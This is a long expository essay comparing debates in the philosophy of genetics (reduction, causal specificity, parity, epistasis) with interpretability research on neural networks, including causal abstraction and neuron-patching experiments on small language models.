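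These counts are of the parts needed to keep the model's predictions on ordinary text nearly intact, and any one behavior may depend specifically on far fewer. Many of the 286,000 neurons may affect a behavior only because the model needs them to function at all, just as some genes affect a fly's eye color only because the fly would die without them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace the circuits behind particular outputs. A researcher may therefore be able to get a reasonably short list of causes without a sparse autoencoder, although the list will rarely have only one entry.

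According to the news summary of the debate, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the leading models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be roughly right, because someone might know the main function of nearly every neuron without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them combine to write a proof. As of late November 2026, inneratom-ai planned an independent labeling study of the 90 percent figure.

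### Causal abstraction

Schaffner's reduction functions had to match terms one to one. Causal abstraction, their counterpart in interpretability, is more permissive. It maps a network's internal states to the variables of a simpler algorithm, and it can map a whole group of neurons to one variable, so it can be used even when many neurons contribute to the same function.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define what makes such a map consistent. Let τ be the map, N a step of the network's computation and A the corresponding step of the algorithm. For every relevant state **h**,

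τ(N(**h**)) = A(τ(**h**)).

Running the network for a step and then translating the result must produce the same outcome as translating first and then running the algorithm.

A stricter test intervenes on the network. For example, the function XOR returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for it uses two intermediate variables. P is 1 if at least one input is 1, Q is 1 if both are, and the output is 1 when P is 1 and Q is 0. A researcher who thinks a certain neuron carries Q can run the network on (1, 1), where P and Q are both 1 and the output is 0, and replace the neuron's activation with the one it has on (0, 0), where Q is 0. Under the algorithm, P is still 1 and Q is now 0, so the output should change to 1. If the network's output does change to 1, the proposed match between the neuron and Q passes. The test is demanding because both original inputs produce 0,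 so the 1 cannot have been copied over with the activation. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

The statement "Q is 1 if and only if this neuron's activation exceeds some threshold" has the form of a bridge law. It is also a factual hypothesis, as Nagel thought a bridge law could be, and an experiment can refute it. But it applies to only one trained network, and a network trained from a different random start may need a different mapping. In this respect it is closer to Kimbrough's token-token reductions, which identify one gene in one bacterium with one stretch of DNA, than to the general laws Schaffner wanted.

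### When any map is allowed

Most researchers restrict the map to linear functions, in effect assuming that features are directions in activation space, though the definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily powerful.

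The rough reason is easy to see if every input puts the network into a different internal state. One could then define the map as a list that pairs each state with the values of P and Q found by working through the algorithm by hand on the input that produced it. The list would match the algorithm on those inputs even if the network computed its answer in an entirely different way, because whoever wrote the list carried out the algorithm. Interventions make the map harder to construct, since it must also lead from altered values of P and Q back to suitable network states, but a powerful enough map can do that too.

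Kitcher imagines a reductionist who defines "gene" by listing the structure of every gene there ever was. An unrestricted map from network states to an algorithm's variables reaches a perfect match in the same way, by adding entries until nothing is left over. Kitcher's list at least describes real genes, but the map fits false algorithms as well as true ones, so its success is no evidence for any of them. Sterelny and Griffiths raise an objection closer to this problem, that alleles defined by their obedience to Mendel's laws cannot explain those laws. Similarly, if a researcher assigns a state to "Q is 1" because Q should be 1 there according to the algorithm, the assignment cannot show that the network computes Q.

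So the map between network and algorithm has to be simple enough that it cannot compute the algorithm itself, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how simple. Allowing more complicated maps increases accuracy, but causal abstraction alone doesn't determine how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Requiring linear maps solves this problem only if networks encode the information they use linearly, which needs separate evidence.

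### How many explanations fit one small network

Restricting the map does not guarantee a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and check each one. Their first example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

The researchers first looked for circuits by removing every neuron and connection outside a candidate circuit and checking whether what remained still computed XOR perfectly. Eighty-five circuits did. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values were consistent with the neuron's activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, more than 45,000 in total.

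Next they worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for it. They tested two of the 56 algorithms for XOR that a network of this depth could contain under their assumptions. Both matched the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 places. An experimenter who had thought of only one of the two would have found perfect causal evidence for it.

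As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median for perfect matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

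Some of the differences among the 85 circuits are probably trivial. Adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit leaves it perfect, so some of the circuits may differ only in their idle neurons. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove this redundancy, but Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for simplicity did not leave a single explanation in their experiments. The tasks are also tiny compared with what language models do. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. That network is still very small, but there is no obvious reason for the problem to disappear with scale.

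Genetics has nothing quite like this. Hull's difficulty was that dominance has different mechanisms in different cases, but each case has one mechanism, and biologists know what it is in wrinkled peas. In the XOR network, the usual tests do not settle which mechanism is at work even in a single case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a unique idealized explanation, given by its computations over its own representations. They may be right, but a unique explanation is of limited use if researchers' tests cannot distinguish it from other explanations.

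Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that a network can have several explanations. If the purpose of an explanation is to predict or control the network, several may serve equally well, just as physicists use two formulations of mechanics that posit different quantities and make the same predictions. But someone who wants to know which procedure a model used to reach an answer needs to know which explanation is true.

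### Complete access

The analogy with genetics has an important weakness, which is that a network's weights and activations can all be observed. Kitcher and Rosenberg wrote about organisms whose chemistry was largely unknown, so a biologist could always hope that better data would reveal a simpler relation between genes and traits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the network researcher to a biologist who knows the precise reactions in every cell of the body and the shape of every relevant molecule. An experimenter can also change one activation and nothing else, whereas Bridges had to count thousands of flies whose other genes varied.

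This access removes some obstacles. Geneticists often cannot separate the effects of neighboring variants, but a researcher can switch off two neighboring neurons separately. The obstacles that remain are harder to blame on missing data. Méloux and colleagues had every weight and activation of their XOR network and still found tens of thousands of acceptable explanations. More measurement would not have helped, because they lacked a criterion for choosing among those explanations.

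Researchers can inspect every component of a large language model, but they cannot check every possible circuit because the number of circuits grows too fast with the model's size. They rely on shortcuts that test components one by one, so almost all combinations of components remain unexamined.

### Whether Waters' reply carries over

Waters answered Rosenberg by arguing that classical geneticists explained differences in traits by differences in genes, and never needed a gene for each trait. Ablation and patching seem suited to this kind of explanation. If a network's output is f(a, c), where a is one component's activation and c is everything else, including the input, patching compares f(u, c) with f(v, c) for two activations u and v. When substituting one attention head's activation changes "Paris" to "Rome", the researcher has found a difference in activation that causes a difference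 in output, even if the head does other things and the answer requires many other components.

To that extent Waters' reply works for networks, and better-controlled experiments support it. But the difference principle was informative because geneticists could leave most of c unspecified. A single patch on one pair of sentences fixes c completely, so it establishes little beyond a fact about those two sentences. A result comparable to one from Morgan's laboratory would be an effect that stays the same across a broad, describable range of inputs.

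The network's response to an intervention can make its effects less uniform. Hu and colleagues describe how, after researchers ablate an attention head, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. They compare this with experiments on zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the component did nothing. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to alter many neurons to disrupt a network's recall of a fact, which suggests that such null results will be common.

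Interpretability researchers also want to explain more than the geneticists Waters describes did. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance (whether changing it changes the behavior) from its causal role (the operation it performs). Morgan's group could show that *pr* makes the difference between red and purple eyes and leave the pigment chemistry to others. Interpretability researchers who hope to recover a network's algorithm have to answer the equivalent question themselves, so Waters' reply defends their claims about which parts matter but not their claims about what those parts compute.

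Experimenters also differ in the values they compare. The alleles in Waters' examples really varied among the flies, and patching at least uses an activation that the component has on some real input. Setting an activation to zero, however, may put the network in a state that no input would produce. The result then shows how the component could affect the output, but that effect may not account for the variation in outputs that the researcher set out to explain.

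## Which causes count most

Philosophers of biology debating genes also had to distinguish causes that could change an outcome from causes that account for its actual variation. A fly with the normal allele has red eyes only if it also has working enzymes, the raw materials for the pigment and enough oxygen to stay alive. Waters replied to Rosenberg that gene differences cause trait differences, but that by itself does not explain why biologists should single out the gene from the other causes.

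### The parity thesis

Susan Oyama, and later Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray, argued that genes are one necessary cause of development among many, and that none of these causes is privileged. This parity thesis is associated with developmental systems theory, which treats an organism's development as the product of interacting causes, including genes, the rest of the cell and the surroundings. According to the thesis, anyone who credits genes with carrying information or directing development must apply the same standard to the other causes and accept the result. Its defenders accept that DNA and temperature do different things, but deny that such differences separate genes from all the other causes.

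Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, grants that other factors in the cell are as necessary as genes, even for something as close to DNA as the order of amino acids in a protein. Waters connects this problem with John Stuart Mill's puzzle about what, apart from people's interests or biases, could justify calling some causes operative and others mere background. A house fire requires both a spark and oxygen, but an investigator reports the spark as the cause. If that choice reflects only what investigators care about, then geneticists' attention to genes may also reflect only a reductionist bias, as their critics alleged.

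The biologist Günter Wagner, in a 2004 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave a practical answer: researchers concentrate on genes because a long history of hard work has made molecular genetics a powerful way to study development. This is probably true, but Oyama could accept it, because it explains a habit of research and doesn't identify a difference between the causes themselves, which is what Waters wanted to find.

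### Actual and potential difference makers

A potential difference maker is a cause that would change the effect if the cause itself changed. According to *Causal Specificity Biological Possibility and Non-parity*, a cause is an actual difference maker if both it and the effect vary in a specified population, and the variation in the cause accounts for at least part of the variation in the effect. If the population is the houses on a street, some of which burned down, oxygen does not account for which ones burned because all of them contained it, but a spark might. In a factory that normally keeps oxygen out of its tanks, a leak of air could be the actual difference maker.

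In this account, human interests still influence the choice of population. But once someone has chosen a population, what varies in it and what that variation does are matters of fact. Those facts are enough to answer Mill's puzzle without appealing to bias.

The molecular case works the same way. The RNA molecules in a bacterium differ in sequence. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that builds RNA along a DNA template, is necessary for all of them. But if the same kind of polymerase builds two RNA molecules, the difference between their DNA templates can explain why one has an A where the other has a G, while the polymerase can't.

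Waters adds specificity as a second criterion, because a crude on–off switch can actually vary just as DNA can. James Woodward defined specificity more fully in 2010. A cause is specific to its effect if both can take many values, each value of the cause produces one value of the effect, few values of the cause produce the same value of the effect, and most values of the effect can be produced by some value of the cause. Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, compares a light dimmer, which allows fine control over brightness, with an on–off switch. DNA comes close to meeting the conditions for specificity for RNA sequences, and slightly less close for proteins, because several groups of three nucleotides can code for the same amino acid.

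### Specificity in bits

Whether DNA is more specific than other causes, and by how much, is hard to judge without a measure. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, supplied one from information theory. It rests on entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the effect E takes each value e with probability p(e), its entropy is

H(E) = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e).

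For n equally likely values this is log₂ n, so two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit and four have 2 bits. The specificity of a cause C for the effect E is then

I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ).

The last term is the average uncertainty about E that remains after an experimenter sets C to a known value. The hat on C shows that the experimenter sets the value rather than just observing it. This distinction matters because two things can vary together without either causing the other. The difference between the two terms, called mutual information, is how much one learns about the effect by controlling the cause.

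Suppose that the four DNA bases are equally likely at one position in a gene, that each fixes a different RNA base at the matching position, and that polymerase is always present. Before the intervention, the RNA base has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once the experimenter sets the DNA base, the RNA base is certain, so DNA has a specificity of 2 bits. The polymerase has a specificity of 0 because it has only one state, and setting it to that state doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the RNA base.

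Now suppose that polymerase is present with probability p, and that without it there is no RNA. Setting the DNA base determines the RNA base only when polymerase is present, so the specificity of DNA falls to 2p bits. Setting the polymerase determines whether there is any RNA, so its specificity is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which can't exceed 1 because the polymerase has only two states.

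| Chance that polymerase is present | Specificity of DNA | Specificity of polymerase |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 90% | 1.8 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.2 bits | 0.47 bits |

The chemistry is the same in every row, but polymerase is as specific a cause as DNA when it is present half the time and a more specific one when it is rare. The distribution of the DNA bases matters just as much. If one base occurs 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent, the specificity of DNA with polymerase always present is only about a quarter of a bit, and if every copy has the same base it is zero. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the specificity of a cause is not well defined until someone chooses a probability distribution over its states.

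### RNA splicing

Splicing, in which cells cut pieces out of an RNA molecule, can yield several proteins from one gene. The fruit fly gene *DSCAM* is an extreme case. It contains sets of interchangeable segments, and the cell keeps one from each set, which allows 38,016 combinations.

The nerve cells in one fly's brain have essentially the same *DSCAM* sequence. Weber reports that Griffiths and colleagues calculated that splicing has a specificity of log₂ 38,016, or 15.2 bits, among such cells, while DNA has a specificity of 0. For a family of about 100 vertebrate genes for proteins that help cells stick together, each with about 150 splice variants, they calculated a specificity of 7.2 bits for splicing and 6.6 for DNA, so both mattered.

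These figures assume that every splice variant is equally common, although the calculation was meant to describe actual variation. Weber objects that equal frequencies are very unlikely. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make DNA the more specific cause in the fly's brain. Even if half of all *DSCAM* molecules were a single variant and the rest were spread evenly over the others, splicing would have a specificity of about 8.6 bits, compared with zero for DNA.

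Splicing is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that DNA alone determines sequences in a specific way, but it is less damaging to Waters's view. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* points out that Waters used DNA as the main example of an actual difference maker, but that other variables can also meet the criterion. When the question is why two nerve cells in one fly make different versions of the protein, the criterion correctly picks out splicing.

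Weber tries to defend a greater role for DNA by counting only the variation that biologically normal interventions could produce. Such an intervention, for example a mutation of one nucleotide, has a non-negligible probability of occurring through natural processes and leaves the rest of the organism working normally. Weber uses this standard because actual variation depends too much on which population one studies, while the range of physically possible variation includes absurd cases, such as splicing enzymes that recognize a different signal after every cut.

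On this standard, splicing has no hidden reserve of variation. The enzymes cut RNA at particular signal sequences, and a given RNA molecule is unlikely to contain a second complete set of signals that altered enzymes could use. Changing the enzymes would therefore stop splicing and not create new variants, so *DSCAM* stays at 15.2 bits. DNA does much better. A protein of 333 amino acids offers 333 × 332 / 2 pairs of places where two amino acids could change, and Weber allows 20 possibilities at each place:

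log₂(333 × 332 / 2 × 20²) ≈ 24.4 bits.

Allowing every possible sequence of that length would raise the figure to about 1,440 bits, but Weber does not need to count them all, since most will never exist. The smaller figure is somewhat high, because changing one nucleotide can usually turn an amino acid into only about six others. Using six gives about 21 bits, which is still more than the figure for splicing.

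The equal weights are harder to defend. Over a few generations, almost no copies of a gene acquire a new mutation, so weighting the sequences by how often they occur would bring the specificity of DNA close to zero. Weber gives every reachable double mutant the same weight, yet sets aside splicing errors partly because they are rare. Equal weights make sense if the question is how finely DNA could control a protein, but they don't help explain the differences among the cells of one brain. The disagreement is partly about which of these questions biologists are asking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Pierrick Bourrat and María Ferreira Ruiz later complained that participants in the debate had used "causal specificity" ambiguously.

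Even if Weber is right, his result covers only the sequences of RNA and proteins, not when and where a cell makes a protein, or traits such as eyes, wings and behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia stresses that one can give DNA a special role in determining sequences without accepting the sweeping theory that genes direct all of life, which was the main target of Oyama and of Griffiths and Gray. Waters later wrote that explanations by molecular genes leave a "vast explanatory void". So the parity thesis fails as a claim about every effect in the cell, but it may still hold for many of the traits that first interested people in genes.

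### Neurons that act like a background condition

A neural network also has far more necessary parts than anyone would want to name in an explanation. Researchers usually support the claim that a few neurons matter by intervening on them and comparing the result with the same intervention on random neurons. In an example from Cammarata's essay for Goodfire, the language model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, a film in which Scar kills the father of his nephew Simba. With 18 neurons that seemed to concern the film removed, the model answered "Simba" and gave "Scar" a probability of 0.24. With 18 random neurons from the same layers removed instead, it gave "Scar" a probability of 0.91.

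Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary and whether another group would work as well. The experiments used smaller models and newly chosen groups of 12 neurons, so they do not test Goodfire's 18. A group of 12 has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz measured the effect of each one.

The first study used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. Yavuz measured the margin between the logits of the correct letter and the wrong one. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in two layers that reduced the margin when set to zero.

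Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons changed it by about 0 percent. The 12 neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect. The ranking of the subsets stayed nearly the same when Yavuz rephrased the questions. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after the two options swapped places. On ten new questions, zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 24 percent. Many researchers would take this as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

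Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values on other capital questions. The margin changed by about 0 percent when the other question had the same correct letter, and by about 1 percent, in the model's favor, when it had the other letter. So there was no sign that the neurons carried information about Paris, or even about whether the answer was A or B. Their activations were nearly constant, typically differing by 0.12 from their average on the other questions, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them removed a steady signal that the model needed for all these questions.

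In Waters' terms, the group is a potential difference maker that makes little or no actual difference among the tested questions. Yavuz does not discuss genetics, so this reading is an inference by analogy, but the match is close. The neurons resemble a polymerase that is always present. Zeroing them in half of all runs has an effect, but it introduces variation that the model does not produce by itself. Their specificity is close to zero over the activations they actually take on these questions.

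Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, examines a related contrast in biology. A single protein can trigger the growth of a whole body part, but biologists call it a permissive cause if its presence only switches that growth on. An instructive cause helps determine what grows. Yavuz's 12 neurons look permissive, since they help the model answer but do not affect which answer it gives.

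As with genes, this verdict depends on the population. All the prompts had the same format, with three worked examples followed by a question with two options. The neurons' activity might differ much more between these prompts and ordinary prose. If so, the neurons might help explain why the model answers these prompts with a letter but continues prose with a sentence. Yavuz claims only that the neurons showed no content specific to the tested questions.

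Comparing the group with random neurons could not have revealed the problem, because most random neurons are not necessary. Similarly, removing polymerase would have a much larger effect than removing a random protein, but a biologist would be wrong to conclude from this that polymerase determines the sequence of the RNA. Yavuz therefore recommends a second control, in which the researcher substitutes activations from other inputs of the same kind.

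### Neurons that change with the question

The second study used questions that require two facts. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model can first identify Simba and then recall that Scar killed Simba's father. Simba is the bridge in this chain of facts. Yavuz wrote 20 such chains and tested three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The models could recall nearly all the separate facts but could combine them in only about half the chains. When they failed, they typically gave the bridge as the answer.

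For each chain that a model could answer with a sufficient margin, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations, only at the last token of the prompt, with those from the simpler question whose answer is the bridge, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counted as "flipped" if the model then ranked the first token of the bridge above the first token of the correct answer.

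| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Chains flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Chains where the model's written answer began with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Chains flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons needed for a flip, across chains | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Chains flipped by either of two subsets with no neuron in common | 3 | 7 | 7 |

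These neurons are better candidates for actual difference makers. Their activations differ between two real questions, and replacing their values on one question with those from the other shifts the answer in the expected direction. Patching typically lowered the correct answer's logit by 3.7 and also raised the bridge's by 4.1.

However, part of the effect is not specific to the bridge. When Yavuz patched the same neurons with activations from a two-fact question in a different chain, the margin typically fell by 85 to 92 percent, though this varied widely between chains. Patching from the matching simpler question lowered it by about 150 to 190 percent, enough to reverse the preference. So roughly half the drop may come from disrupting the route to "Scar" rather than from supplying "Simba". Yavuz therefore does not claim that the neurons encode only the bridge.

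The groups also did not work as a general store for bridges. The ranking of subsets stayed nearly the same when Yavuz rephrased the question. But when Yavuz patched one chain using the group selected for another, with activations from the patched chain's own simpler question, the margin typically fell by only 9 to 18 percent. A position in DNA can hold any of four bases, each with its own effect on the RNA. A group of neurons with comparable specificity would yield "Simba", "France" or "Kenya" depending on which activations were patched in. Yavuz found no such group, but selected neurons for one chain at a time and might have missed neurons that serve all the chains.

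In most chains whose answer flipped, a few of the 12 neurons were enough to flip it, typically four in Qwen and two in the other models. In 17 of these 28 chains, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. It can therefore be true that the 12 neurons changed the answer even though none of them was necessary. Méloux and colleagues had found many competing explanations in tiny networks built for the purpose. Yavuz's result raises the same concern for language models that answer ordinary questions, though only for subsets of neurons picked in advance.

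Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with an original margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This makes sense because a small push can reverse a weak preference, and many subsets can supply one. But Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, and the chains with large margins may differ in other ways. Yavuz also identified the separate subsets by their effect on the margin, without checking what the model wrote. Yavuz did have the model write an answer for four subsets of Qwen neurons in the Lion King chain. All four produced "Simba", but they all shared the same two neurons.

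In peas, likewise, recessive alleles at either *P* or *V* can remove the stiff inner layer of the pod, but in a cross where the plants differ only at *P*, the actual difference maker is *P*. Waters' criterion gives a single answer there because breeders can find or create populations in which one gene varies and the other doesn't. In Yavuz's experiment, the selected neurons all change value when the question changes, so the actual variation doesn't distinguish one sufficient subset from another. A researcher can patch the subsets separately, but this shows what each could do by itself, and Waters meant his criterion to require more than that.

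## When gene effects do not add up

When several causes vary, the effect of each may depend on the others. Geneticists call such dependence between genes epistasis, and they use the word in two senses.

William Bateson introduced the term in the early 1900s for cases in which one gene masks the effect of another. The pea locus *Mfa* fits this sense, because its recessive form hides the effect of the deletion that otherwise bunches a plant's flowers. In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher used a broader idea, a departure from additivity. Suppose that changing gene A alone changes a trait by d(A), changing gene B alone changes it by d(B), and changing both changes it by d(AB). The epistasis is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

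E = d(AB) − d(A) − d(B).

If the effects add up, E is zero. Masking makes E nonzero, but so does a weaker dependence in which one mutation makes the other's effect somewhat worse.

### Nine purple sweet peas to seven white

Bateson and Punnett crossed two varieties of sweet pea that both bred true for white flowers, and all the offspring had purple flowers. When the purple plants fertilized themselves, the next generation had about nine purple plants for every seven white ones.

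Two genes explain this. One white variety is *CCpp* and the other is *ccPP*, so every hybrid is *CcPp*. If the genes assort independently, 9/16 of the hybrids' offspring have at least one *C* and at least one *P*, 3/16 have only *C*, 3/16 have only *P*, and 1/16 have neither. In Mendel's peas, one gene affects seed shape and another affects seed color, so the four corresponding groups look different and appear in the ratio 9:3:3:1. But a sweet pea needs both *C* and *P* to make purple pigment, so the last three groups are all white and the ratio of purple to white is 9:7.

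Mendel's laws hold here without exception, since they describe how plants pass on alleles, and the interaction occurs later, between genotype and phenotype. Fisher's formula can be applied by scoring a purple plant as 1 and a white plant as 0. In a plant with neither dominant allele, adding *C* or *P* alone changes nothing and adding both raises the score to 1, so E = 1. In a purple plant, removing either allele or both lowers the score to 0, so E = −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 again. The interaction is the same in both directions, but the effect of changing one gene alone is 0 in the first case and −1 in the second.

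### Double mutants in yeast

To find out how common such interactions are, geneticists need a rule that predicts the combined effect of two mutations that do not interact. For growth rates, they usually multiply the two effects. If one mutation reduces a yeast strain's growth to 80 percent of normal and another reduces it to 50 percent, multiplying predicts 40 percent for the double mutant, while adding the losses predicts 30 percent. A double mutant that grows at 40 percent shows no interaction under the first rule and a positive one under the second. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* recommends a rule under which most pairs of mutations count as non-interacting. That is sensible for finding unusual pairs, but it means that the finding that most genes do not interact partly reflects the choice of rule.

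The largest map comes from Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*. They made about 23 million double mutants of budding yeast, covering 5,416 of its roughly 6,000 genes, and measured how well each grew. Cells die without an essential gene, so for those genes they used mutant versions that still partly work at a moderate temperature. They found about 550,000 negative interactions, in which the double mutant grew worse than expected, and about 350,000 positive ones, in which it grew better. In the most extreme negative cases, cells survived either mutation alone but not both.

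At an intermediate confidence threshold, the average gene interacted negatively with about 2 percent of the genes tested and positively with about 1 percent. About 97 percent of pairs therefore showed no clear interaction, but the average gene had about 165 interaction partners. Essential genes had about five times as many as nonessential genes.

These interactions are also evidence about how the cell works, because genes whose products work together tend to interact with the same partners. Costanzo and colleagues used this to investigate an essential gene whose function nobody knew. Its partners resembled those of genes that help finish the ends of RNA molecules. When they damaged the gene, cells made errors in that process.

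### Lewontin on variance and causes

Studies of human traits seem to conflict with the yeast map. Geneticists divide the genetic variation in a trait into an additive part and a remainder due to interactions. They calculate the additive part by giving each allele a fixed average effect and summing these effects. This part is usually much larger than the remainder, which might suggest that genes mostly act separately.

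In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that this kind of conclusion does not follow, because dividing up variance is different from dividing up causes. He was mainly concerned with attempts to divide a trait between genes and environment, and used the example of two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks makes no sense. An analysis of variance on a set of walls built the second way would still produce numbers, but they would describe how those walls differ, not how much of any one wall each man built.

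The same holds for two genes. Suppose that organisms carry one copy of each gene, as yeast cells can, and that a trait appears only if alleles A and B are both present. Each allele has frequency p, and having one does not affect the chance of having the other. Allele A makes a difference only in organisms that have B, so on average it raises the trait by p, and B does the same. Whether an organism has a given allele varies with variance p(1 − p), so the additive part of the trait's variance is

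2 × p² × p(1 − p) = 2p³(1 − p).

The trait appears in a fraction p² of organisms, so its total variance is p²(1 − p²). The additive variance is a share 2p/(1 + p) of this total, which is two thirds when p is 0.5 and about 95 percent when p is 0.9.

| Alleles present | Actual trait | Share of organisms, p = 0.5 | Additive prediction, p = 0.5 | Share of organisms, p = 0.9 | Additive prediction, p = 0.9 |
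|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 25% | −0.25 | 1% | −0.81 |
| A only | 0 | 25% | 0.25 | 9% | 0.09 |
| B only | 0 | 25% | 0.25 | 9% | 0.09 |
| Both | 1 | 25% | 0.75 | 81% | 0.99 |

At a frequency of 0.9, the additive model makes an absurd prediction for organisms with neither allele, but only one organism in a hundred has neither. The mechanism is the same in both populations, and it is not additive at all, because neither allele has any effect without the other. A good additive fit therefore does not show that causes act separately.

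### The case for additive models

*Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) draws the same distinction between how genes act and how a population varies, but uses it to defend additive models. If gene interactions seldom produce much interaction variance, anyone predicting traits in a population can mostly ignore them.

Hill and colleagues draw part of their evidence from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary. If gene effects add up, identical twins should be twice as similar as fraternal twins, while interactions would make them more than twice as similar. Across 86 traits studied by one Australian laboratory, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins. A shared upbringing would lower this ratio and could hide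 some interaction, but Hill and colleagues think it unlikely that the two effects cancel so exactly.

Hill and colleagues explain the result by allele frequencies. In the two-gene example, the additive share falls to 18 percent when p is 0.1, but then only 1 percent of organisms have the trait, and the total variance is only about 0.01, compared with 0.15 when p is 0.9. They found the same pattern in a wide range of models: interactions matter most at frequencies where the genes contribute little variance. They also expect most alleles to be rare or very common, and additive effects tend to dominate at those frequencies. For a model like the sweet pea's, with two copies of each gene, the additive share is 57 percent when all frequencies are one half, as they are after a cross between pure varieties. It rises to 76 percent under the frequencies Hill and colleagues expect in a population of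 1,000 without selection.

If this explanation is right, crosses between inbred lines should show more interaction variance than ordinary populations. Hill and colleagues looked at maize, where researchers have studied both, and found the results inconclusive. Hemani, Knott and Haley (2013), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability*, dispute the assumption that selection makes no difference. They argue that most of the genetic variance that persists under selection is not additive, and that the additive variance geneticists estimate is probably a by-product of it. *Open problems in human trait genetics* describes the additive model as so mainstream that researchers commonly adopt it without justification, but also cites a large review of twin studies as strong evidence for it.

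Hill and colleagues make a good case for the additive model in breeding, where the aim is to predict which animals will have the best offspring. But they also warn that an allele's average effect may vary widely between populations. In the two-gene example, A's effect is 0.5 in one population and 0.9 in the other because B is more common in the second. The additive model also poorly predicts what would happen if someone changed the genes directly. In the second population, it predicts that an organism without A would lose another 0.9 by losing B, but the organism would lose nothing.

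### How much interaction proteins need

A similar disagreement has arisen over single proteins, where researchers can make and measure nearly every combination of a set of mutations. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, reanalyzed 20 such experiments. They gave each amino acid a fixed effect, added up the effects, and passed the sum through an S-shaped curve, because measurements have lower and upper limits. This explained a median of 91 percent of the variance. Interactions between pairs of amino acids raised this to 96 percent, and three-way interactions added little.

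Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, objected to the curve because many of the experiments measured energies, and there is no known biochemical reason for these to follow one. They also argued that the apparent simplicity depends on how one defines an effect. Their example was four genotypes with the values 0, 0, 0 and 1, the same pattern as the sweet peas. If effects are measured from a starting sequence with the value 0 whose single mutants also have the value 0, the pattern is pure interaction. But if an effect is the average difference a mutation makes across all sequences, each mutation has its own effect, and together these effects account for two thirds of the variance. Both definitions describe the same data, and the complete models make the same predictions.

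In their *Response to “Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple”*, Park and colleagues maintain that interactions among three or more amino acids contribute negligibly in all 20 experiments. This may well be right, and it is useful for predicting a protein's function without measuring every variant. However, pairs of amino acids could still interact substantially, and an averaged additive effect can absorb some of those interactions. The result also may not extend beyond proteins. *Inference and Visualization of Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps* analyzes a short RNA sequence that helps start translation. At four of its positions, three-way interactions explained more variance on average than the additive effects did.

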